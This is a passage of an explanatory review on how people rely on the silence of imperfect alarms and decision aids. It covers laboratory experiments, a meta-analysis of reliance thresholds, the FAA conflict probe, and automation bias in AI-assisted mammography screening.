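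Every group used the same two aids. The worse one had an NPV of 0.92 and the better one 0.97. Threats appeared on about 30% of trials. In the table, "figure shown" means the figure a participant would most naturally apply when the aid was silent.

| Information | Worse aid: figure shown | Worse aid: blind reliance | Better aid: figure shown | Better aid: blind reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 92% | 84% | 97% | 91% |
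| Overall percentage correct | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 69% | 38% | 89% | 60% |

Reliance follows the figure shown in every row and column, although silences were equally accurate for all three groups. Only the predictive values give the chance that a silence is right. The overall percentage combines silences with alarms, which were right only 54% of the time with the worse aid, so it makes silences look less accurate than they were. The correct-rejection rate is the chance that the aid stays silent when nothing is wrong, but the operator wants to know whether anything is wrong. To work out the NPV from that rate, participants would also have needed the hit rate and the base rate, and they weren't told the base rate. Many of them may have read 69% as the chance that a silence was right.

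In this case the misreading makes people check too much, but it could also make them check too little. The detector in the chemical plant had a correct-rejection rate of 0.6 throughout, yet when 81% of containers were defective its NPV was only 0.41. An operator who read the 0.6 as the chance that a container was sound when the detector stayed silent would have trusted that silence too much.

Participants who relied more on the aid scored higher. Those who had the predictive values or the overall percentage outscored those who had the hit and correct-rejection rates, mainly because they tracked better. With the worse aid, the three groups averaged 10.97, 10.58 and 9.93 points per trial, in the order of the table. The first two did not differ significantly, even though they differed greatly in how much they relied on silence. This may be partly because people who learned that alarms were right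 only 54% of the time checked more of them, which used up some of the time they had saved by relying on silence.

With these payoffs the best reliance rate was 100%, as stated in a dissertation that Yang later supervised. Du and colleagues instead call the predictive values the "gold standard" of behavior. They reason that an operator whose aid has an NPV of 92% needs to check only eight of every 100 silent sites, so reliance of 84% is fairly close to the best possible. This is probability matching, which does worse than full reliance because the operator doesn't know which eight silences are wrong. Their finding still holds, because the group with the predictive values was the closest to the best strategy.

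Schuler reanalyzed the same data by splitting each block of 50 trials into halves and counting individuals. With the worse aid, 14 of the 20 people who had the predictive values relied on at least 90% of silences in the second half, compared with two who had the overall percentage and five who had the hit and correct-rejection rates. Among people who had the hit and correct-rejection rates, the number who checked at least 90% of silences grew from six in the first half to 11 in the second with the worse aid, and from three to six with the better aid. So 50 trials of practice did not stop the rates from misleading people, even though they saw after each trial whether the aid had been right, and practice may have reinforced the checking.

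These results matter because manufacturers and test developers usually publish hit and correct-rejection rates. Earlier attempts to help operators with a hit rate alone had also failed. Du and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson in which participants did the same kind of tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks as Parasuraman's participants. They learned beforehand that the automation was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" reliable, but seemed to do no better than people in a previous study who had no such information.

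### Predictive values against no information

Du's experiment had no group without figures, so it could not show whether the predictive values helped or the other figures hurt. Schuler's second study compared three groups of 26 people over 100 trials, all with an NPV of 0.75 and a PPV of 0.67. One group received no information, another received the predictive values as percentages, and the third received them as frequencies, such as "30 out of 40".

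The idea of trying frequencies came from research on medical diagnosis. Schuler cites a 1998 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, who gave 48 physicians the information needed to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians got it right in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as natural frequencies, which make the calculation easier. Schuler's participants already had the answer, so the format could help them less.

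| Information | Blind reliance, first quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | People who relied on at least 90% of silences, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 4 of 26 |
| Predictive values as percentages | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 5 of 26 |
| Predictive values as frequencies | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 10 of 26 |

The informed groups seem to have settled sooner, and the group with frequencies started at a level of reliance that the others reached much later. The differences in average reliance were not statistically significant, though. Schuler reports a highly significant difference in the number of committed reliers (chi-square = 16.6), but that value comes from adding up the counts for all four quarters, so each participant is included four times. In the last quarter alone, the counts were 4, 5 and 10 out of 26, and differences of that size could easily be due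 to chance (p is about 0.12). The group without information also came from the earlier experiment, so any difference in when or how the researchers recruited people could affect the comparison.

Total scores did not depend on the information. Schuler attributes this to the feedback after each trial, which let the uninformed participants catch up. That seems right, and it limits how far the result applies to workplaces, where an operator may never hear about a miss and so cannot learn from it. Disclosing the NPV should help more there, though these experiments did not test this because all participants received feedback.

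Even the informed participants relied on only about half of the silences, though relying on all of them would have earned the most. An NPV of 0.75 isn't enough on its own to decide whether to check. In the chemical plant, with the lower estimate of what a check cost, the same NPV would have justified checking every time. Participants here would also have needed to know that a check lost them about 4 points and gained 1.25, which they had to work out for themselves. A display showing both the NPV and the level below which checking is worthwhile would spare them this calculation, but neither study tested one.

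False information about an aid's accuracy may do less harm than feared. Schuler describes an experiment by Laura Barg-Walkow and Wendy Rogers in which people dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some first read statements that made the aid sound better or worse than it was. Compliance and reliance both improved over two or four days, and the statements affected neither, apparently because experience outweighed what people had read.

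However, operators learn slowly from experience how reliable an alarm's silence is. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how accurately people judge a decision aid as they see more of it and as its errors become more or less conspicuous. Silence is hard to judge on both counts, because misses are inconspicuous and a good alarm makes few of them. Schuler's participants with an NPV of 0.96 had 56 silences in the whole session, two of which were misses. An aid with an NPV of 0.99 would produce two or more misses in 56 silences about one time in nine, so even a participant with a perfect memory could not have been sure which of the two aids it was, although the first is wrong four times as often when silent.

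## Twenty-two studies pooled: reliance and checking at different predictive values

In the Michigan experiments, reliance on silence did not rise steadily with the NPV. Schuler's dissertation also pools published studies in a meta-analysis, which covers many more people and several laboratories.

### From 20,485 records to ten articles about silence

Schuler searched six digital libraries for work from January 1996 to June 2021, using terms such as "trust", "reliance" and "automation", and found 20,485 records after removing duplicates. Schuler and a colleague screened the records independently. They kept experiments in which people did at least two tasks at once, had help from a fallible aid that gave a yes-or-no diagnosis, and could choose how to respond to it. Most of the discarded records reported no experiment with people. The two read the remaining 110 articles in full and dropped 91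 that didn't give enough data to work out the aid's accuracy and at least one rate of response. They found three more articles in the reference lists of the other 19.

Only ten of the 22 articles reported how people responded to silence. Nine gave rates of blind reliance and two gave rates of checking. One gave rates of agreement, which don't show whether people checked before accepting the silence. When an article showed its results only in a graph, Schuler estimated the values from it.

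Data points from one article tend to resemble each other because they come from the same laboratory, task and payoffs. Schuler therefore used multilevel models, which fit one line through all the points but let each article depart from it. In Schuler's final models, articles can differ in slope but share the same starting value at an NPV of zero. The published slope is roughly the average of the articles' slopes. One drawback is that the model can represent an article whose participants relied heavily at every NPV only by giving it a steep slope.

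### What a ten-point rise in NPV changes

The table gives the average rates and their change, in percentage points, with a ten-point rise in the predictive value, such as from 0.80 to 0.90. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from Schuler's test statistics.

| Response | Average rate | Change per ten-point rise | Range | Articles | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
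| Relying blindly on silence | 60% | +8.9 | +4 to +14 | 9 | 82 |
| Checking silence | 35% | −9.0 | −12 to −6 | 2 | 20 |
| Following alarms blindly | 44% | +7.4 | +6 to +9 | 12 | 93 |
| Checking alarms | 59% | −5.2 | −8 to −3 | 3 | 21 |

If the negative predictive value (NPV) rises by ten percentage points, people accept about nine more of every 100 silences without looking and check about nine fewer. The models' slopes are 0.89 and −0.90 for silence and 0.74 and −0.52 for alarms, and all four differ reliably from zero. Schuler also reports that the slopes for relying and checking differ significantly from each other, but this adds little, since a person who checks a silence is not relying on it blindly.

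The evidence that silence and alarms differ is weaker. Blind reliance rose slightly more steeply with the NPV than blind compliance did with the PPV, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Checking fell more steeply for silence than for alarms, but that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). Schuler advises caution because the sample was small.

There is another reason to be cautious about the comparison of checking rates. A rational operator might check alarms mostly when the PPV is near 0.5, as Manzey and colleagues had expected of their participants, and a straight line fitted to that pattern would be almost flat. Silence is rarely wrong more than half the time, even in the laboratory, so the checking rates for silence come mostly from the range where checks should fall as accuracy rises. Checking could therefore look more sensitive to the accuracy of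 silence than to the accuracy of alarms, even if people treated both alike.

People also accepted a larger share of silences than of alarms without checking (60% against 44%), but the silences were probably correct more often. In the chemical plant, for example, the five levels of NPV averaged 0.78 and the five levels of PPV averaged 0.5.

### Where the two lines cross

The lines for blind reliance and checking cross at an NPV of about 60%. For alarms, they cross at a PPV of about 70%. Schuler calls these crossing points choice thresholds, where operators switch from checking the system to following it blindly.

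The lines show no sudden change of the kind "threshold" suggests. If people rarely intervene during a silence without checking first, the lines cross where they accept half of the silences and check the other half. In that case, blind reliance is about 41% at an NPV of 0.5 and 59% at 0.7, based on the pooled slopes. The crossing point also doesn't describe what any one operator does. In the last quarter of the first Michigan experiment, most participants relied on either nearly every silence or almost none. A group of such people can average 50% reliance at an NPV of 0.6 without anyone changing strategy at that value.

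The crossing point doesn't show when people should check, either. By the checking rule, checking when the alarm was silent was worthwhile in the chemical plant below an NPV of somewhere between 0.71 and 0.89, but in the drone task only below about 0.21. An operator who checked only below 0.6 would check too little in the plant and too much in the drone task. Because the burden of checking differs so much between these tasks, a pooled average may not suit any of them.

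Schuler treated everything except the aid's accuracy as noise, and some of that noise is large. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, one of the pooled studies, blind reliance on the same aid ranged from 38% to 84%, depending on which accuracy figures people saw. By the pooled slope, the NPV would have to change by more than 50 points to produce that difference.

### Twenty points from one laboratory

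Schuler does not name the two articles that supplied the checking rates for silence, but they are almost certainly the chemical plant studies. Manzey and colleagues let participants check green lights in three of their four experiments, at five levels of NPV each, giving 15 data points. Gérard and Manzey's 2010 study used the same range of predictive values and also recorded checks. Five points from it would bring the total to exactly 20. The 21 points on checking alarms would also fit if a third article contributed one.

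Both studies come from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin and use the same simulated plant. If they also share participants, up to five of the 20 points are duplicates. The slope of −0.90 is then a result about one task and one detector. Schuler's significance test doesn't account for this, because it treats the 20 points as almost independent. Also, no model can estimate from two articles how much laboratories differ.

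If the identification is right, the 20 points also lie at only five values of NPV. The groups at 0.41 are so far from the rest that they account for about two-thirds of the spread in NPV on which the slope depends. Nobody measured checking between 0.41 and 0.72, so the crossing point at 60% comes from a straight line drawn between two clusters of data. But Manzey and colleagues found that reliance changed in steps.

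The evidence on blind reliance is broader, with 82 points from nine articles, but its slope is less certain than the slope for checking (the range in the table is wider). This is probably because results differ between laboratories, which the checking data cannot show because all 20 points come from one laboratory. The data strongly support the finding that reliance rises with the NPV, but they don't establish how fast it rises or where checking overtakes it.

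### The 70% threshold is about performance

Schuler notes that the crossing points are close to a threshold of 70% from an earlier pooled analysis, and concludes that operators check appropriately. That analysis, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), looked for the accuracy at which a fallible aid starts to help. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with an aid and people without one. They scored each comparison as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of accuracy. The line through these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a confidence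 interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

That threshold concerns whether to have the aid at all, while the crossing point at 60% describes how often people check when the aid they have is silent. An aid can be well worth having even if people still need to check every time it is silent, as with the cargo scanner. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below the performance threshold of about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it.

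The two thresholds also use different scales. Reliability here means the share of all occasions on which the aid is right, alarms and silences combined. Schuler's example detector has a reliability of 62% at a base rate of 10%, below the 70% threshold, yet it is right 96% of the time when it is silent. The two faulty voice alarms that Dixon and colleagues tested were both 60% reliable, but their NPVs were 1 and 0.56. Reliability alone is therefore not enough to decide whether an operator should check such a system when it is silent.

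The 70% figure is less firm than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. They excluded seven of the original studies, mostly because these lacked a usable comparison with unaided people, and added three. Their 34 comparisons gave a threshold of 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and without those two the analysis would have found no threshold. Both came from the Illinois laboratory and used similar flight tasks.

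### Counting every correct silence

Rein and colleagues wanted the threshold to judge the conflict probe, software that warns US air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft will come too close. FAA engineers tested the probe by replaying recorded traffic from the Washington control center. They shifted some flights in time to create conflicts, because controllers resolve most real ones before they happen. A conflict was defined as two aircraft coming within five nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other.

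The engineers also had to decide which pairs of aircraft to count as cases where the probe was right to stay silent. They included every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet, about 17,000 pairs. With those pairs included, the best version of the probe had a reliability of 0.964. When Rein and colleagues left correct silences out of the calculation, the figure was 0.192.

The best hit rate (0.91), false-alarm rate (0.035) and PPV (0.198) that they report imply roughly these counts per 10,000 pairs:

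| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 86 | 347 |
| Silence | 8 | 9,559 |

The counts are approximate, since the best values may come from different test runs, but they reproduce both reliabilities closely. Nearly all of the 96% consists of correct silences. A probe that never gave an alert would have been right about 99% of the time, and so would have looked more reliable than the real one. Four out of five of the real probe's alerts were false, which fits the general view among controllers that it gave too many.

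Many of the correct silences were easy. Some people at the FAA argued that the probe deserves no credit for staying silent about two aircraft 24 miles and 3,000 feet apart, because a controller would not be concerned about them at all. The probe reaches the required 70% reliability only if at least about 740 of its 9,559 correct silences are counted.

The studies behind the threshold have the same problem. According to Rein and colleagues, some reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of all events. One aid in their analysis, from a 2003 experiment by Edward Hitchcock and colleagues, counts as 95% reliable although it caught only 40% of the events it was meant to detect. A threshold on this scale therefore combines several definitions of accuracy.

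The NPV depends less on which silences are counted. It is about 0.999 if every pair counts and about 0.99 if only 740 correct silences do. The probe may have failed to warn at all even less often than these figures suggest, because the engineers counted late alerts as misses, and very few conflicts went completely undetected. But a probe that never gave an alert would also reach 0.99.

### Silence in the laboratory and at work

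About 1% of the Washington pairs were conflicts, even after the engineers created extra ones. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, 46 of 80 encounters were conflicts. Even Schuler's example detector has a negative predictive value (NPV) above 0.99 when the base rate is below about 3%, and most of the pooled data come from conditions with a lower NPV than that.

Extending the pooled line into this range gives odd results. Blind reliance would rise by less than one percentage point between an NPV of 0.99 and 0.999, although silence is wrong ten times as often at 0.99. Under the checking rule, that tenfold difference can decide whether a check is worth making. The line for checking also never reaches zero. At an NPV of 0.999, people would still check about 14% of silences, or more than 1,300 of the conflict probe's 9,567. If they chose those silences at random, they would find about one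 of the eight missed conflicts.

The pooled data can't show whether real controllers would check more or less than that. They might check much less, since participants in the second chemical plant experiment already checked almost no green lights at an NPV of 0.98. Or they might check more, because they are trained for the work and a missed conflict can kill people.

A better scale for rare events would be the number of silences per miss, plotted logarithmically, which gives the step from an NPV of 0.99 to 0.999 as much room as the step from 0.9 to 0.99. Experimenters would need far longer sessions to test the upper end, because at an NPV of 0.999 a participant encounters an average of one miss per thousand silences.

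## Breast screening: images that the software leaves unmarked

Radiologists who read screening mammograms routinely work at a negative predictive value (NPV) of about 0.999. Breast screening programs offer mammograms, which are breast X-rays, to women without symptoms, and specialist readers decide whom to recall for further tests. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened has cancer. In 1998 US regulators approved the first commercial software that searches mammograms for signs of cancer. By 2010, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, readers used such software for about 74% of US mammograms.

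### Marks, scores and unmarked images

The early software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks areas that look suspicious. According to the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, readers generally examine the images first, then review the marks and decide whether to change their assessment. Current AI systems also score a region or a whole examination, for example from 1 to 100, and some sort women into low, intermediate and elevated risk groups.

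The software can therefore leave a whole examination unmarked, or only part of one. If it marks a harmless spot but not a cancer elsewhere in the same examination, the reader gets an alarm that does not point to the tumor.

The reader of an unmarked mammogram normally has the image on the screen already, so relying on the software without checking is a matter of degree. A reader may look for less time, or may want stronger evidence before recalling the woman. Even experts who check the image overlook some visible cancers.

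Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer and that the software has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% (medical studies would give both its sensitivity and its specificity as 90%). Among 10,000 women the counts are:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| Unmarked | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |

The software's negative predictive value (NPV) is 99.93%, only about half a percentage point higher than the 99.4% for software that marks nothing. But an unmarked result lowers a woman's risk of having cancer to about a ninth of what it was, from one in 167 to one in 1,492.

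The same compression makes it hard to compare readers by their NPVs. In a study reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6% and an NPV of 99.9%, while an AI system had 74.4% and 99.8%, counting only its elevated-risk results as positive. The AI missed more than twice as many cancers, but its NPV was only 0.1 percentage points lower.

### How far silence should move a reader

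An unmarked image multiplies the odds of cancer by

**(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)**

In the example this is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so a reader who weighs the evidence correctly should require nine times stronger evidence to recall a woman with an unmarked image than they would without the software. According to Meyer and Kuchar, the size of this adjustment depends only on the aid. The reader's skill and the harm of missing a cancer affect the starting threshold, but not how far it moves.

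The radiologists in the 2025 study, who had a sensitivity of 88.6% and recalled 6.7% of healthy women, can serve as an example of readers without software. The table applies Meyer and Kuchar's model, in which a reader's impressions of healthy and cancerous images form two overlapping bell curves. The table assumes that the reader and the software make unrelated errors.

| Reader | Images | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
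|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | All 10,000 | 53 of 60 | 666 |
| With software, moving the threshold | 1,048 marked | 53 of 54 | 245 |
| With software, moving the threshold | 8,952 unmarked | 4 of 6 | 93 |
| With software, moving the threshold | All 10,000 | 57 of 60 | 338 |

The reader who moves the threshold finds more cancers overall and recalls half as many healthy women, but finds only about 65% of the cancers on unmarked images, compared with 89% without software. Keeping the old threshold for unmarked images would catch 1.4 more cancers and recall about 500 more healthy women, or roughly 360 for each extra cancer. The radiologists' original threshold implies that they would accept only about 110 such recalls for each extra cancer.

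A reader who finds fewer of the unmarked cancers may be relying too much on the software, or may only have become stricter about recalling patients. A stricter reader should also make fewer false recalls. If false recalls do not fall, or fall far too little to explain the drop in cancers found, the reader is probably looking less carefully.

Real readers may not adjust fully. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. One exception occurred when a cue was highly valid. Participants then seemed to attend less to the signal itself, even though the signal alone was still more informative than the cue.

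### Cancers that early software missed

The first evidence on unmarked cancers came from a follow-up to a British trial. In the trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without marks from a computer-aided detection (CAD) system, and the marks had no significant effect on average performance. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. For the follow-up, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers chosen so that the software had missed 20 of them.

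Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers then gave the cases to 19 other readers without the marks, to see whether they were simply hard.

| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the marks | Recalled by readers without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
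| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The last column shows that many of these cancers were hard for people too. Experienced readers who knew the tumors' locations judged that six were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers with the marks still recalled far fewer of the wholly unmarked cancers (33%) than readers without the marks (54%).

Some of the gap could come from readers sensibly setting a stricter threshold for recall when images were unmarked, since readers with the marks also recalled fewer healthy women with unmarked images (6% against 12%). Under the bell-curve model, a threshold strict enough to halve these false recalls would have lowered the share of unmarked cancers recalled from 46% to about 32%. The actual share was 21%, which suggests that readers also searched less thoroughly.

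The comparison is weakened, though, because Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the marks also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that this group was stricter or less skilled to begin with.

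The readers had learned to use the software when it performed better. In the trial's sets of cases, between 75% and 92% of wholly unmarked images were healthy, but in the new set only 18 of 27 (67%) were. The researchers did not tell the readers about this change, and some seem not to have noticed it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

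Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead readers in two ways. Readers may end their search early, or they may see a suspicious spot and decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. Their analysis of the original trial fits the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy case without the software tended to move toward "no recall" when they had it. The designers had intended the marks to draw attention to possible cancers, not to help readers decide whether a spot they had already seen was cancer.

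### Searching for rare cancers in the laboratory

An experiment in which cancers are rare requires thousands of images, more than radiologists have time to read. Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, therefore trained people with no medical background to search real mammograms for cancers that the researchers had pasted in.

In one experiment in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), 24 people each searched 5,000 images, 2% of which contained a cancer. Red boxes simulated the software's marks. Of the images with cancer, 60% had a box around the cancer, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. Of all the images without a box, 99.5% were healthy. In a later experiment, participants searched for any of four cancers and four benign masses. The table shows the percentage of cancers missed in both experiments by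 these participants and by separate groups who had no software.

| | One kind of cancer | Several kinds of mass |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box | 25.8% | 16.3% |

For one kind of cancer, people using the software missed cancers in unmarked images two and a half times as often as people who never had it. Averaged over all the cancers, the software brought no gain, as people missed 11.5% with it and 10.2% without it. A stricter threshold for reporting cancer doesn't explain the extra misses, because false alarms on unmarked healthy images were no lower with the software (2.0%) than without it (0.2%). People using the software also dismissed those healthy images faster, in 0.67 seconds on average compared with 0.93, so they seem to have stopped looking sooner. But they had also searched five times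 as many images, so boredom may have contributed.

In the second column, by contrast, people who had to look for several kinds of mass were no more likely than people without software to miss a cancer that had no box. But their false alarms on healthy images without a box rose from about 13% to 32%, so they had become readier to report something. They did worst when the cancer was outside the box. They missed nearly a quarter of these cancers, and recognized the ones they did report as cancerous only 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box. A box in the wrong place may have drawn attention away from the cancer and made it seem less suspicious.

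An explicit all-clear can lead people to miss more than no message does. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a written message in four experiments, each with 36 to 39 students. Every student saw 300 images, 30 of them with a cancer. In two experiments the software gave a message only when it detected a cancer, and in the other two it also labeled the remaining images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Silence and the all-clear labels were equally accurate, at about 95%, but students missed more cancers when every image carried a message. False alarms did not differ. The chemical plant's green light may therefore have encouraged more reliance than a blank panel would have, though nobody has compared the two there.

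US regulators require readers to examine a mammogram before they look at the software's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether this order helps. In one session, 20 students saw the software's box together with the image. In another, they gave their own answer first, then saw the box and answered again. Misses fell from 29% to 21% when they answered first, with no rise in false alarms.

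The gain came entirely from images with a box in the wrong place. Students missed about as many cancers in images without a box under both arrangements, and they missed more of the correctly boxed cancers when the box came second (11% against 6%). The gain on wrongly boxed images may not be real, because students answered only "present" or "absent". A student who overlooked the cancer but changed the answer to "present" after seeing a box around healthy tissue would count as having found it. Kunar recommends that future experiments ask people to point to the cancer.

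When students could choose whether to see the software's opinion after searching an image themselves, they asked for it on only 34% of images, and about as often when a cancer was present as when it was not. They missed more cancers (32%) than when the boxes appeared automatically (26%), but raised fewer false alarms. Offering the software's opinion after people have done their own search therefore helps only if they look at it, and the experiments do not show that it helps them find cancers the software leaves unmarked. Kunar also describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who expected to see marks afterwards looked at less of the image in their first search than people who expected none.

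Warnings have had limited success. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told some participants that the software's marks could make them miss cancers. A mild warning changed little. A strong warning that told participants to ignore the marks reduced false alarms, and it reduced misses when a mark was in the wrong place. But when only 10% of images contained a mass, it reduced only false alarms.

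### Wrong "normal" verdicts from current AI

Current systems detect far more cancers for each false mark than the software Alberdi and colleagues studied, but radiologists still seem to follow their mistakes. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a *Radiology* study of 60 mammograms, 14 of which the AI wrongly classified as negative. On those 14, radiologists' sensitivity was 32 percent higher without the AI than with it. If that is a relative difference, radiologists with the AI found about three-quarters as many of these cancers. If it means percentage points, the loss was larger.

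AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* appears to describe the same study, which it calls a pilot, with a first round read without AI and a second read with it. If the same radiologists took part in both rounds, the result cannot come from a difference between two groups of readers, as it could in Alberdi's study. Any memory of the images from the first round should also have helped in the second, which makes the loss more convincing. But the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, counting false alarms, a far higher rate than radiologists would meet in a screening clinic.

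*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarizes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion. They presented the suggestions as coming from a new AI system, and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, which suggests that expertise protects only partly. These figures cover wrong ratings in general, so they do not show how often readers accept a false "normal".

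Radiologists also look at images differently when they have AI. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and found that they were more accurate with AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). In an example from AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the AI rated a healthy woman's examination low risk, and one radiologist's gaze covered 9.2% of the breast, compared with 12.3% without the AI.

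Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and for marked cancers it probably is. But readers took the time for marked areas from the areas that the AI left unmarked. Half of the women in this experiment had cancer. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe called for a test at the much lower rate found in real screening, which he assumed to be about 0.4%.

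### Outcomes in the Swedish trial

The largest randomized test in a screening program is the Swedish MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women. In one half, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other half, an AI system scored the examinations, one radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. In the interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

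In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, include the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

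These results are good evidence that the whole arrangement works at least as well as two radiologists, but they do not measure how much the radiologists relied on low scores. In the worked example above, a reader with software found more cancers overall but fewer of the unmarked ones. The trial's totals would look much the same whether its radiologists studied the low-scoring images carefully or hardly looked at them.

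The trial's own data could help answer the question. Researchers could run the software on the images from women whose radiologists had no AI, pick out the cancers with low scores, and compare how many of these the radiologists recalled in each half of the trial. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two sets of cancers should be about equally hard to see. Part of any difference would still come from having one reader instead of two.

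The benefit is not guaranteed elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls when radiologists reading alone began using an approved AI tool.

### Letting software clear images alone

In the Swedish program, at least one radiologist still read every woman's images. The next step would be to let the software clear low-risk images with no human reader. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested this on past examinations from Norway. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If radiologists found 60 cancers among 10,000 women, they would have to read about 7,000 low-scoring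 examinations to find one of those cancers.

By the threshold calculated above, the US radiologists would accept about 110 false recalls to find one more cancer. As a rough estimate from the checking rule, reading the 7,000 low-scoring examinations would then be worthwhile only if they falsely recalled fewer than about 1.6% of those women, even before counting the reading time. They recalled 6.7% of healthy women overall, though presumably fewer of those whose images looked plainly normal. A screening program that gave more weight to missed cancers would accept a higher rate of false recalls.

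Readers might also do better on the images that remain. If the software removed 70% of examinations, the share with cancer would rise from 0.6% of all examinations to about 2% of the rest. Kunar's participants missed far fewer targets when targets were common, but she compared rates of 2% and 50%, and nobody knows how much a rise from 0.6% to 2% would help.

Any such program would have to test its own cut-off, because estimates differ. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* gave an earlier estimate that leaving the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations unread would miss 0.3% of the cancers found at screening, a sixth of the Norwegian figure for the same share.

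Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Iris Chen, who led what appears to be the same US study that found an NPV of 99.8% for the AI. Chen and colleagues argue that radiologists could spend less time on negative examinations because the NPV is high and the AI rated 58% of digital mammograms low risk. But a high NPV is weak support when cancer is so rare. It is more persuasive that the low-risk group contained only 6% of the cancers. If 6 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, that is about one cancer per 1,600 women in the low-risk group.

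*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* measures harm against current practice. In its example, the software ruled out 85,220 examinations, 223 of which contained a cancer. Radiologists had recalled 141 of the women with cancer and missed the other 82. Only the 141 count as a loss, since the other 82 would have gone undetected anyway. The software did not rule out another 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If radiologists found half of those when they had fewer images to read, the net loss would be 108 cancers.

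This is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt the software, but the cancers missed by both are a serious objection to treating its silence as a second opinion. A woman with one of those 82 cancers gets a false all-clear under either system, so the silence is wrong for about one woman in 380, not the one in 600 that the net figure suggests. The radiologists missed 37% of the cancers that the software had ruled out, while radiologists in the US study missed only 11% of all cancers. Software and radiologists therefore tend to overlook the same tumors, and the second check finds fewer of the first one's misses than it would if their errors were unrelated.

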